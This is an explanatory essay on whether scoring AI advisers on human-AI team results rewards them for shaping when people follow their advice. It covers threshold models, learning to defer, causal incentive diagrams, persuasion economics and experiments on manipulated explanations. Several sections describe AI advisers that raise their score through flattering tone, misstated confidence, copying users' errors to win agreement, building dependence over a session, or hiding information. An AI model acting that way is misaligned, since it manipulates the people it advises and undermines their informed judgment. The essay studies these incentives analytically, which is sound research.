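# Does Scoring AI on Team Results Reward It for Shaping Human Reliance?

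## How a model is scored on what a human-AI team achieves

In AI-advised decision making, a model makes a recommendation and a person makes the final decision. For example, a loan officer sees "will repay, 83%" on a screen, then either approves the loan or works through the file. Developers usually train such models for accuracy, as if the model would act alone. Some researchers now train them on the result that the person and the model reach together. They call this team utility, which is the value of the final decision minus a penalty for the person's effort.

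Scoring a model on the team's results makes its score depend on the person's behaviour. Advice helps only if somebody follows it, so a model trained on team utility can gain by giving better advice or by changing when people follow it. Researchers disagree about whether this pushes a system towards manipulating its users, being honest with them, or helping them overcome their own mistakes.

### The payoffs and the acceptance threshold

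Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, set out a deliberately simple one. The model's recommendation has two parts: a label (repay or default, say) and a confidence, which is the probability the model assigns to that label. The person sees both and then does one of two things. To accept is to pass the label on as the final decision. To solve is to ignore the advice and do the task unaided. The payoffs are these:

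| | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −β |
| Solve | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Here β (beta) is the penalty for a mistake, and λ (lambda) is the penalty for the time and effort of solving a case. A third number, a, is the chance that the person gets a case right when working alone. This chance is the same for every case, which is a strong assumption.

Suppose the person takes the stated confidence q at face value. Accepting is then worth q − (1 − q)β on average, and solving is worth a − (1 − a)β − λ. Setting the two equal gives the lowest confidence at which accepting makes sense, the acceptance threshold:

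c = a − λ/(1 + β)

A sensible person will accept advice somewhat worse than their own work, because doing the work themselves takes effort. The drop in quality they will accept shrinks as mistakes become more serious.

In the example that Bansal and colleagues use for most of their experiments, the person is always right when they do the work (a = 1), a mistake subtracts one unit from the score (β = 1) and solving subtracts half a unit (λ = 0.5). Solving is then worth 0.5 and accepting advice that is right with probability q is worth 2q − 1, so the threshold is 0.75. The loan officer should take advice that is right nine times in ten, which is worth 0.8, but should open the file if the advice is right seven times in ten, which is worth 0.4.

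### What the new loss changes

Training adjusts a model to lower a number called the loss. Log-loss, the usual choice for a classifier, penalizes the model on every case according to how little probability it gave the true answer. Bansal and colleagues replaced it with the negative of expected team utility. With the numbers above, a case scores 0.5 whenever the model's confidence in its label is below 0.75, because the person will solve it anyway. At or above 0.75, the case scores 2p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave the true answer. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.8 and a wrong answer scores −0.8, because the model gave the true answer only 10% probability.

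Below the threshold, a model's score doesn't depend on whether it is right. A model that is 60% confident scores 0.5 either way. Freshly initialized models were unsure about nearly everything, so small changes to them made no difference to the score and training stalled. The researchers solved this by starting from a model they had already trained for accuracy.

The team's return depends on which side of the threshold a case falls on. If the model's label is right 95% of the time but its stated confidence is only 70%, the officer solves the case and the team gets 0.5. If the stated confidence rises past 75%, the officer accepts the same label and the team gets 0.9 on average. But if the label is right only 60% of the time, moving the case across the threshold lowers the team's return from 0.5 to 0.2. Under these payoffs, getting the officer to accept helps exactly when the advice is right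 more than 75% of the time.

The researchers built an artificial dataset to show this trade-off. On it, the retrained linear model (which predicts from a weighted sum of the inputs) lost 16.5 percentage points of accuracy, but the team's actual payoff rose from 0.593 to 0.654. The model became less accurate on cases the simulated person would solve anyway, in exchange for more cases where the person could safely accept its answer.

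### Results on credit and hospital data

The results on real data were less clear. Bansal and colleagues reported two measures of team utility. Expected utility is the quantity in the loss, computed from the model's predicted probabilities. Realized utility, which they call empirical utility, is computed from the actual outcomes using the payoff table. The two measures diverge for two of their linear models, one for credit risk (the FICO dataset) and one for deaths in hospital (MIMIC). Each cell gives the result of ordinary training first and team training second.

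| Dataset | Accuracy | Expected utility | Realized utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 0.729 → 0.482 | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| MIMIC | 0.881 → 0.877 | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |

In both rows, expected utility went up while accuracy and realized utility went down. The FICO model learned to be uncertain about every applicant, so the simulated officer solved every case, which gives the team a utility of exactly 0.5. This slightly improved expected utility, the measure used in the loss, but lowered realized utility by 0.075 per case because the ordinary model had been helping the team. The MIMIC model made more high-confidence predictions than before, but its team's realized utility still fell slightly.

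The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between metrics, a familiar problem in machine learning where improving the metric used in training doesn't improve the one that matters. To check whether training had simply failed to find the best model, they reduced the data to two input features and searched exhaustively for the best linear model, and the mismatch persisted.

The formula in the loss undervalues accurate, moderate confidence, so a model can score better by overstating its confidence or by leaving the case to the person. Suppose a model says 80% and is right 80% of the time. Under the payoff table, accepting its advice earns 0.6 on average. The formula credits 0.6 for each right answer and −0.6 for each wrong one, which averages to 0.36, less than the 0.5 for leaving the case to the person. If the model claimed 100% on the same cases, the formula would credit the full 0.6. This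 conflicts with Bansal and colleagues' presentation of expected utility as the measure that encourages well-founded probabilities. No one was misled in these experiments, since a threshold rule stood in for the person throughout.

The results also depend heavily on the assumptions about the person. If the person working alone is right 80% of the time instead of always, the threshold falls to 0.55. The FICO model then no longer shifts toward low-confidence predictions, and its gain in expected utility is 0.133 instead of 0.013. If the penalty for a mistake is five units instead of one, the gain on MIMIC disappears.

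### Putting people into the score

This scheme assumes that the person is rational, is equally good at every case, and believes whatever confidence the model states. Bansal and colleagues warn that accepting confident advice without further thought "can be dangerous" in real settings. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) drops the assumption that stated confidence is accurate. Under its rule, the person follows the AI only when its stated confidence is above a switch-point, where the AI's actual accuracy equals the person's own. If stated confidence is accurate and there is no penalty for effort, this threshold is the same as before.

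Another way to model the person is by their self-confidence. Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, assumed that people take advice when they have little confidence in their own judgment, and trained an image classifier to concentrate on those cases. They tested it on 130 people, who sorted pictures of everyday objects and dog breeds. The retrained classifier was less accurate than a standard one, 67% against 73%, but people using it got 75% of the pictures right, against 68% for people using the standard one. Most of the benefit came on pictures that people found hard. The researchers had stopped training both classifiers early, since a fully trained one would have left people little to contribute, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about stronger models. Still, the result is evidence from real users that a less accurate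 model can help people more. In the model of the person used for training, acceptance depends only on self-confidence, so the classifier's outputs can't change how often that modeled person follows it. Training could therefore only improve the advice where people were expected to take it.

The newest version of the objective removes that protection. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) starts from evidence that people lose trust in an AI that contradicts them when they feel sure. The paper assumes that the chance of an unsure person following the AI equals the share of "sure" cases on which the AI agrees with that person. The person ignores the AI's advice on sure cases, so agreeing there, even with a mistake, doesn't directly lower the team's accuracy, and it makes the person more likely to follow the AI when unsure. With simulated users on the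 same kind of pictures, a model trained this way was 65.0% accurate and its team 70.9%, compared with 69.9% for a standard model and 69.1% for its team.

### Trust, reliance and calibrated confidence

Amin and colleagues use "trust" and "reliance" interchangeably, which suits their equations, where a single number stands for both. Most of the literature distinguishes them. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the person's behavior. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it, since an operator may trust a machine and still have no time to switch it on. People can also rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until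 the ship ran aground (overreliance), and how some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them (underreliance).

Trust in an AI system only partly predicts reliance on it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between self-reported trust in an AI system and the tendency to follow its advice, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) likewise treats overreliance as behaviour rather than a feeling, and adds that the relationship between trust and reliance is not linear. A team score measures what people do, so a system could in principle raise the score without making anyone trust the system more.

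Appropriate reliance is harder to define. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing views and little agreement on how to measure it. Ten of the studies measure only whether people followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice. Ten others also use the person's first answer to measure whether the advice changed it for better or worse. Both approaches judge the person by how the case turned out, which can mislead. In the running example, an officer who accepts advice that is right 80% of the time has chosen well but will still be wrong in one case in five, and scoring those cases as overreliance faults the officer for bad luck.

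*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. It measures reliance as the probability that the person follows the AI when the two disagree, and the appropriate level is the one the ideal decision-maker would show. This fits well with the threshold rule, which is also a rule for choosing before the answer is known. The paper also separates the value lost when people follow the AI too often or too rarely from the value lost when they follow it at the right rate but in the wrong cases.

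To avoid that second error, the team needs some signal of which cases are which, and the model's stated confidence is the obvious candidate. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right, so that 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are correct. Calibration alone does not make confidence useful. A model that gives 70% confidence on every case and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but at a threshold of 0.75 the loan officer will never accept its advice, and the team earns 0.5 per case. Suppose the same model learns to tell its cases apart and gives 90% confidence on half of them and 50% on the rest, and is calibrated on both halves. The officer accepts its advice on the first half and solves the second half alone, which raises the average payoff to 0.65 even though the model's labels, and therefore its 70% accuracy, have not changed. This raises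 the question of whether such a score rewards a model for being right or for being followed at the right moments.

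## The view that team scoring rewards control over reliance

A team score rewards a model for both, and a little algebra separates the two rewards. Write ρ (rho) for the chance that the person accepts the advice on a given case, A for the average payoff if they accept it, and S for the average payoff if they solve the case themselves. Team utility is then

U = ρA + (1 − ρ)S

Training adjusts a model in small steps, each in a direction that should raise the score. No step changes S, because a person who solves a case ignores the advice. A small change to the model therefore changes the team's utility by approximately

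ΔU = ρ × ΔA + (A − S) × Δρ

The first product, the accuracy term, rewards better advice in proportion to how often people take it. The second, the reliance term, rewards getting people to take advice more often where it beats their own work and less often where it is worse.

In the loan officer example, with advice that is right nine times in ten, A is 0.8 and S is 0.5. If the officer accepts such advice 60% of the time instead of following a strict threshold, making the advice one percentage point more accurate raises the team's utility by 0.012, while making the officer one percentage point more likely to accept it raises utility by only 0.003. If the officer accepts the advice only 10% of the time, the gain from accuracy falls to 0.002, while the gain from acceptance stays at 0.003. The incentive to influence reliance is therefore strongest, relative to the incentive to improve accuracy,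 when the advice is good but people are reluctant to accept it.

The core worry about team scoring is that the reliance term depends on how much acceptance of the advice changes, regardless of the cause. A clearer reason, better-calibrated confidence, a flattering tone and a missing caveat all earn the same reward if they change acceptance by the same amount and leave the advice equally accurate.

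Bansal and colleagues' formula also multiplies the chance of acceptance by the gap between accepting and solving. In their experiments, though, that chance jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat on either side. The slope that guides training therefore contains no reliance term, and acceptance changes only when a training step happens to move a case across the threshold. If the person were modeled as gradually more likely to accept as stated confidence rises, the reliance term would enter every step.

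The split has a close precedent in work on performative prediction, where predictions change the thing they predict, as when a forecast of light traffic draws drivers onto the road. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, divide a deployed model's error into two parts. One is its error on the population as it stands, which the model can reduce by learning. The other is the change in error caused by the population's reaction, which the model can reduce by steering people towards more predictable behaviour. *Performative Power* (2022) extends the distinction to objectives other than prediction error and points out that an optimizer free to steer never does worse at its optimum than one that takes the population as given. A developer who looks only at the score therefore has no reason to rule steering out.

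Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call their equation a tautology, and the team version is one too. It shows that there is a second way to raise the score. How much a system could gain this way depends on how easily people's reliance changes.

### A causal diagram of the incentive

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, offer a way to find such routes without knowing any of the numbers. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special nodes mark the system's decision and its score. For an AI adviser, the diagram has two paths:

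- AI output → quality of the advice → team score
- AI output → person's reliance → team score

A system has a control incentive over a variable if influencing that variable would raise its score. Everitt and colleagues define this precisely by imagining that the system could choose an output purely for its effect on the officer's reliance, while everything else stays as its usual output would leave it. The system has a control incentive over reliance if that choice would change the expected score under every optimal policy. They prove that a diagram permits such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the score. The second path above meets this condition.

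An ordinary classifier also affects reliance, since the officer reacts to its stated confidence however the developers trained it. But team scoring makes the score depend on that reliance. Under log-loss it doesn't, so if the classifier makes the officer too trusting, that is a side effect and doesn't improve the classifier's score.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Posts change users' opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system has an incentive to influence opinions. They propose rewarding the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that changing opinions no longer affects the reward. Path-specific objectives develop this idea. An adviser is a harder case than a recommender because the officer needs it to influence reliance somewhat. Training that held reliance at its usual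 level would remove the reward for a misleading tone, but also for an honest "70%" that leads the officer to check the file.

The diagram's inventors acknowledge that it can show that an incentive is possible but not how strong it is compared with others, and that it handles causal relationships that change over time poorly. The algebra partly addresses the question of strength. When accepting and solving are worth the same on a case, A − S is zero and there is nothing to gain from moving the officer toward either one. The incentive grows as the gap between their values widens.

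### Four ways the person enters the objective

"Reliance" covers several different things that a system might influence, and which of them pays depends on how the objective represents the person.

| How the objective represents the person | Example | What it pays to influence |
|---|---|---|
| Their decision is fixed, whatever the system tells them | Basic learning to defer | Which cases the person handles |
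| They respond to each message in a fixed way | An acceptance threshold | What the person sees on this case |
| Their response changes with experience | A coding assistant used for months | What the person will do on later cases |
| They also supply the score | Training on user feedback | How the person judges the result |

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). In the basic version, the system either decides a case itself or passes it to a human expert. The expert gets no advice, so the system can't raise its score through wording, tone or stated confidence. It does control who decides, so ρ in the algebra above becomes the system's own choice instead of a fact about somebody's mind.

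That changes once the expert sees something from the system. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) treats the expert's decision as a function of both the case and the advice. Its system chooses an expert together with a source of advice, and pays for the source when the expected improvement exceeds the fee. An expert who would be a poor choice unaided can become the best choice with the right advice. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) leaves every decision to the person: "the policy decides what the human sees, never what the human decides." This protects the person's formal authority, but it also means the system can raise its score only by choosing what information to show.

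Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested how much this kind of control can achieve. They recruited 272 people for four tasks: estimating whether someone earns over $50,000, predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, spotting biased text, and spotting toxic text. Each person saw an AI recommendation and an explanation that gave a number for how much each feature contributed. For each task, the researchers trained a small neural network to predict the person's decision from this information. The networks were right between 65% and 79% of the time.

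Li and Yin then kept the AI's recommendation fixed and adjusted the explanation until the network predicted the decision they wanted. They started from random numbers and needed no access to the AI model. The only link to the real recommendation was a requirement that the numbers add up to a total pointing the same way. New participants performed significantly better on most tasks when the explanations were designed to improve decisions. When the explanations were designed to bias decisions by characteristics such as sex or race, participants' decisions became significantly less fair. Participants generally noticed nothing wrong with the explanations.

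The experiment shows that a rough model of how people respond is enough to shift real decisions in either direction without changing the recommendation. But Li and Yin chose the targets and optimized the explanations directly, so their result doesn't show how often a system trained on team utility would find the same method.

### When reliance is worth building up

In the setup so far, the person reacts to each message as if it were the first. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that basic performative prediction likewise assumes an environment with no memory of earlier models. Real users remember earlier interactions. In *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) describe a developer who starts by accepting an assistant's code quickly, runs into a few errors, checks everything for a while and then relaxes again. They propose training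 the assistant on the whole sequence of interactions, with a reward at each step that depends on the history.

Their aim is to protect users. A response that users like in the moment can lead to overreliance later, while an admission of uncertainty may be less welcome but help the work in the long run. A score that covers only the present would miss both effects. Yet a score that covers the whole relationship can also reward an AI for using today's message to shape later reliance. Robotics researchers simulate this situation with robots that plan around their partners' trust.

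Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, calculates when an adviser gains by giving up some approval now to increase later reliance. In each round, the adviser can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less useful one that builds dependence. In his numerical example, the second option lowers the user's immediate approval by 0.1 units and raises reliance from zero to 0.01. Every later round in the session then yields an extra 0.01, discounted by 5% per round. These gains total about 0.097 in a 15-round session, which is less than the 0.1 lost, and about 0.102 in a 16-round session. The optimal adviser therefore never builds dependence in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round ones, under the same reward.

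The example assumes that approval rises with reliance and that reliance doesn't fade during a session. Under a team score, each added unit of reliance would contribute A − S in later rounds instead of a fixed bonus, so building reliance would help only if the later advice was better than the person's own work. A longer relationship would still strengthen the incentive to build reliance.

Oberman's adviser earns its reward from the user's approval, so the user is both judge and decision-maker. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives a formal test for the incentive this creates. It compares how a person's reward function (what they value, expressed as a score) would develop if the system did nothing with how it would develop under the system's best policies. If it would develop differently under every best policy, the objective creates an incentive to influence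 the person's values. In the loan example, by contrast, the borrower either repays or doesn't, and pleasing the user doesn't change the payoff for either outcome. A team score based on an independent record of outcomes is safer in this respect than training on user feedback.

### Agreement as the price of reliance

The reliance term appears in a current method, the objective that Amin and colleagues published in 2026. In their confidence-gated probabilistic reliance model of the user, r is the chance that an unsure person follows the AI, and it equals the AI's rate of agreement with that person on "sure" cases. The formula doesn't include time, but r stands in for experience because it makes the AI's influence on unsure cases depend on its record on sure ones. The team's error on unsure cases is r times the AI's error plus (1 − r) times the person's. If the AI is more accurate than the person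 on unsure cases, any increase in agreement on sure cases lowers the team's error.

Suppose people are wrong on half of the cases they are unsure about, and the AI is wrong on a fifth of them. On the cases people are sure about, they are right 90% of the time and the AI is always right, so the two disagree on 10%. Then r is 0.9 and the team's error on unsure cases is 23%. The AI would get a better team score by repeating people's mistakes on the sure cases, which would raise r to 1 and lower the error on unsure cases to 20%. The final decisions on sure cases would stay the same, because people ignore the advice there anyway.

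Amin and colleagues prove that a single model cannot be optimal for both agreement and accuracy when the best model for each differs and people are imperfect. They instead train two models. An "aligned" model learns to reproduce people's answers on cases where they feel sure, and a "complementary" model learns the correct answers on cases where they don't. For each new case, the system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident. On the same pictures of objects and dog breeds as before, the simulated team reached 75.1% accuracy, compared with 70.9% for the best single model trained on team performance and 65.1% for people alone.

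Using two models makes it easier for the system to agree with people, because it no longer has to give up accuracy on hard cases to please them on easy ones. It still gains reliance by agreeing with them, and its aligned model learns their errors as well as their correct answers. The system's agreement with a user on familiar cases is therefore partly evidence that the aligned model has learned to copy people's answers, though the user would naturally take it as evidence of competence.

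The size of the benefit is uncertain. The researchers based people's accuracy and confidence on a pilot study with 4,644 human annotations, but they simulated the decision to follow the AI, using the same formula they had used to design the system. Agreement increased reliance in the test because the researchers had built that effect into the formula. The formula also gives no credit for a correct disagreement that makes a confident person look again, which may be among the most useful things an adviser can do.

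### Selection without intention

One objection is that an incentive in the training objective need not become a goal of the trained model. That is true, and a classifier that outputs a label and a number has no plan to win anyone over, but a model can affect people without aiming to. If versions of a model that shift reliance score higher, and training keeps the higher-scoring versions, the influence will spread whether or not anything in the model represents the officer.

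Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, separate three questions that the objection treats as one. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed if the learning method would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and experience. It is pursued if the model behaves that way. They argue that a performance measure specifies what the model should achieve, while the choice of learning algorithm helps determine how the model achieves it.

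They tested this on deliberately tiny problems. In one, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next turn. The researchers set the agent to maximize only its reward on the current turn, so it should never cooperate. Under plain training, it behaved as expected. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each one still learned only from its immediate reward, but those that happened to have cooperated earlier were scoring higher when the best were chosen for copying.

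Cooperation sometimes persisted without an outer round of selection. Q-learning, a standard method also set to ignore the future, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs because its past and present actions were correlated. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training raised accuracy but also made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among learners that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that an incentive may change the behavior of stronger models without affecting weak ones. The researchers had built the possibility of drift into the simulation, so the result is weak evidence of how large the effect would be on a real news site.

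These results partly support the objection, since plain training did not exploit an incentive that existed. For AI advisers, much depends on where the person's response enters the process. A model trained on stored cases and correct answers gets no feedback on how its advice affects people, so training does not expose it to the incentive. Amin and colleagues' single-model objective includes the person's response in the loss, so training can act on it directly. A developer can also expose the incentive unintentionally when choosing among trained models. Suppose a bank trains ten advisers purely for accuracy, tests each with its loan officers and keeps the one whose team performs best. That adviser may have won because it gave better advice or because its manner made the advice hard for officers to refuse, and the trial would reward either.

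## The view that a shared goal rewards honest advice

The reliance term, (A − S) × Δρ, can be negative. If a flattering tone leads the officer to accept advice that is right only 60% of the time, the team does worse on that case and training penalizes the tone. A system that received a fixed reward for every acceptance would gain from the same tone. A team score based on true outcomes therefore rewards appropriate rather than maximum reliance. This is the main argument that the incentive is benign, since an adviser that shares the user's goal seems to have nothing to gain from misinforming the user. Economists have tested that intuition in models where a "sender" knows something and a "receiver" has to act on it.

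### Cheap talk

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models a sender who privately knows a number and sends a message about it to a receiver, whose action affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk when the message itself doesn't change either side's payoff and the sender is free to lie. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender divides the possible values into intervals and in effect reports only which one contains the true value.

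For example, suppose a broker knows the largest loan a borrower can repay, while the lender knows only that it is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100 thousand dollars. The lender wants to lend exactly that amount, but the broker wants the loan to be 10 thousand dollars larger. The lender can't trust an exact figure, because the broker would inflate it. In the most informative equilibrium, the broker says only whether the amount is below or above 30 thousand dollars, and the lender lends 15 thousand or 65 thousand, respectively.

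If the broker doesn't want a larger loan, the broker can name the exact figure and the lender can believe it. Full disclosure is therefore one equilibrium when their interests coincide. Another is what economists call a babbling equilibrium, in which the broker talks nonsense and the lender ignores every message. The broker loses nothing by talking nonsense to a lender who isn't listening, and the lender is right to ignore it.

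An AI adviser can get stuck in much the same way. If the officer never accepts its advice, ρ is zero and better advice does not raise the adviser's reward. Bansal and colleagues ran into this problem when their untrained models had such low confidence that the simulated person solved nearly every case.

Cheap-talk models also leave open what messages mean. If both sides understood "70%" to mean 90%, saying "70%" would work as well as saying "90%". Shared interests therefore support informative messages, but those messages need not be literally true.

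### Why concealment does not beat full disclosure

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the sender more power to commit. The sender chooses in advance what evidence to produce, the receiver knows that choice, and the sender can't hide or alter the result. In the main example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a prosecutor wants to convict every defendant, guilty or not. The prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Half of the incriminated defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

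The prosecutor gains because his goal differs from the judge's. With a shared goal, the gain disappears. Let p be the receiver's belief that something is true. The expected payoff of each available action is a straight line in p. A rational receiver always picks the highest line, so the value of holding a belief, V(p), follows the upper edge of all the lines. That edge is convex, meaning that it never bends downward. Concealment gives the receiver one message for cases that deserve different beliefs, and a receiver who updates correctly (by Bayes' rule) then holds the average of those beliefs. For any convex V,

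V(average belief) ≤ average of V(belief)

If the sender's payoff is also V, no form of concealment can do better than full disclosure.

In the loan example, accepting a label that is right with probability q is worth 2q − 1 and solving is worth 0.5, so V(q) is the larger of the two. Suppose the model's label is right 90% of the time on half of its cases and 70% on the rest. If the screen shows those figures, the officer accepts the first half and solves the second, and the team earns 0.65 per case. If the screen shows 80% for every case, that figure is still calibrated, but the officer accepts everything and the team earns 0.6. Showing one figure for both groups doubles reliance and lowers the team's score, but an adviser rewarded for each acceptance would still do it.

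The goals don't have to match perfectly for honest advice to be the best choice. Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a lobbyist whose preferred policy is a weighted mix of the best policy for society and a fixed target. Full disclosure is the lobbyist's best choice whenever the best policy for society has more than half the weight, however extreme the target. The broker's bias was more damaging because nothing stopped the broker from lying after learning the facts. Training fixes an AI adviser's behaviour before a case arrives, so in this respect the adviser is like the lobbyist. But Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the person being advised knows the rule the adviser follows, and few users know how their AI adviser turns evidence into advice.

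### How much honesty a threshold enforces

When an officer correctly applies the 0.75 threshold, the model has no incentive to misstate its confidence. The table shows what happens if the model misstates it anyway.

| Label is right | Stated confidence | Officer | Team's return | Return with honest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99% | Accepts | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 70% | Solves | 0.5 | 0.6 |
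| 70% | 80% | Accepts | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 55% | Solves | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No misstatement of the probability raises the score, and only those that cross the threshold for accepting a loan lower it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that a rational receiver needs only a recommended action. A model could show 99% for every loan worth accepting and 55% for every other loan without lowering the score, but an officer who also used the figure to set an interest rate would be badly misled.

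Uncertainty about the user makes the incentive for honesty much stronger. Suppose the penalty for effort, λ, varies evenly between 0 and 1 across officers, and the model has no information about which officer is reading. The officers' thresholds are then spread evenly between 50% and 100%, so almost any misstatement crosses some officer's threshold. Stating q when the truth is p lowers the team's return by 2(q − p)² on average. Showing 99% for a label that is right 80% of the time now lowers the return by about 0.07 per case, and only the true figure maximizes it. The incentive to state confidence accurately is therefore strongest for a model that serves many different people and has little information about each.

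This view assumes that the score comes from true outcomes. Bansal and colleagues instead computed their training loss from the model's own probabilities, so the loss could reward overconfidence even when the simulated user was perfectly rational.

### People who misjudge the evidence

The convexity argument also requires a receiver who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and acts on it. De Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, study receivers who don't, and show that for a large class of common errors, the receiver's belief is a fixed distortion of the correct one. A conservative receiver, for instance, moves only part of the way from the old belief to the correct new one. One of their motivating examples is a well-meaning doctor whose patient reacts too little to bad news.

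Suppose the loan officer knows that the model is right 70% of the time overall, and adjusts only halfway from that figure to the confidence shown on the screen. The officer treats a stated 78% as 74%, and so solves the case instead of accepting the model's label. The team earns 0.5, when accepting would have earned 0.56. If the screen showed 82%, the officer would accept. Showing the true figure lowers the team's result only for labels that are right between 75% and 80% of the time. Outside that range, the officer's mistake doesn't change the decision, so no other figure would do better than the true one.

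Some reasoning errors make honest evidence worse than silence. For example, a loan officer might see a warning flag that catches 80% of defaulters but also marks 20% of borrowers who would repay. If 90% of borrowers repay, only 31% of flagged borrowers would default. An officer who ignores this base rate treats the risk as 80% and refuses every flagged borrower. If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, and the officer has no time to open the file, approving everyone without the flag earns 0.8 on average. The officer earns 0.6 with the flag, and would earn 1 with a perfect flag.

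Bißbort, Heyen and Shayegh (2026), in *Inform and Persuade*, find the same pattern in a general model of a benevolent expert advising a biased person. Partial information can leave the person worse off than none, but full disclosure is optimal if the biases are moderate. Their example is a clinician choosing a test for an enzyme deficiency that makes some malaria drugs dangerous. The result offers limited reassurance about AI advice, because full disclosure in such models settles the question, as a near-perfect laboratory test might, but an AI that is 78% sure can give only partial information.

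People can also understand the evidence and still choose badly. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) analyse an assistant that has exactly the same goal as the person it helps. In one example, the person must choose between two settings for a computer command. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. A short summary identifies the better setting, and the full manual also gives its value. In the model, people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value. With the summary, the person compares an expected 4 with 0 and chooses correctly 98% of the time. With the manual, the person chooses correctly only 73% of the time when the better setting is worth 1. The average result is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The difference is under 2% and depends on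 the assumed pattern of mistakes, but it shows that giving a person more true information can lead to a worse result on average.

When the receiver is irrational, the form of a truthful message matters too, and so can its timing. De Clippel and Zhang construct a case in which a person would take an action after either of two messages, but not after a single message that replaced both and recommended that action. Azrieli and Das (2025) find in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that releasing information in stages never helps the sender when the receiver is rational, but often does when the receiver is not.

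### Messages that cannot carry the truth

Even when the user is rational, the assistant's messages may be too simple to convey everything it knows. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a user asks for a list of the available versions of a software package. The assistant knows which versions will work on the user's machine but can communicate this only by hiding entries. Its best policy is to hide the versions that won't work. Hiding entries removes information, but a user who knows the policy learns more from the short list than from the full one.

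The paper therefore distinguishes single actions from whole policies. An optimal assistant may have to take actions that hide information, but the assistant and the person always have an optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't hide information. If the assistant can send the person unlimited messages that take no time or effort, it doesn't need to hide anything at all. Emmons and colleagues caution that real messages take time and effort to read and that people may misunderstand them.

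The loan officer would face the same problem if the screen could show only a "high confidence" badge, which the bank defines as 80% or more, and the officer accepted every case that had one. For a label that is right 77% of the time, leaving the badge off is truthful and scores 0.5, while showing it scores 0.54. Literal honesty lowers the score here, but the bank could prevent this by redefining the badge or showing the percentage.

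Sometimes a model's message is too narrow for honesty to be enough, even though honesty doesn't lower the team's score. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) argues that calibrated confidence alone isn't enough for a person to know when to defer, because that depends on how the person's judgments relate to the model's. Imagine a model that shows 80% confidence for a group of loans and is right on 80% of them. It is always right about salaried borrowers, who make up half the group, but right only 60% of the time about the self-employed. An officer who knew this would accept the model's answers for salaried borrowers and assess the others independently, for an average score of 0.75. An officer who sees only the confidence number accepts every answer and averages 0.6. No other single number would raise that score, so the model has no incentive to misstate its confidence.

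Limits on what the person can tell the assistant can reward outright falsehood. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, a person chooses between two computers for a job, and the assistant must later choose one for her. It needs to know whether she prefers machines built for graphics processors, but both available computers are built for ordinary processors. If she simply picks the machine she likes better, the assistant's best strategy is to make one of them look like a graphics machine and watch what she does. This incentive remains even if the assistant can send her messages, but disappears if she can tell the assistant what she prefers.

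### Interests that the score leaves out

In these examples, the assistant's goal is the person's goal, but a team score is only somebody's estimate of that goal. Bansal and colleagues' team score counts correct decisions and effort. It leaves out whether the officer stays skilled enough to judge a loan unaided, and whether the officer has a real say in decisions the bank holds them responsible for. Bansal and colleagues themselves mention "inappropriate transfers of responsibility" when they warn about unthinking acceptance.

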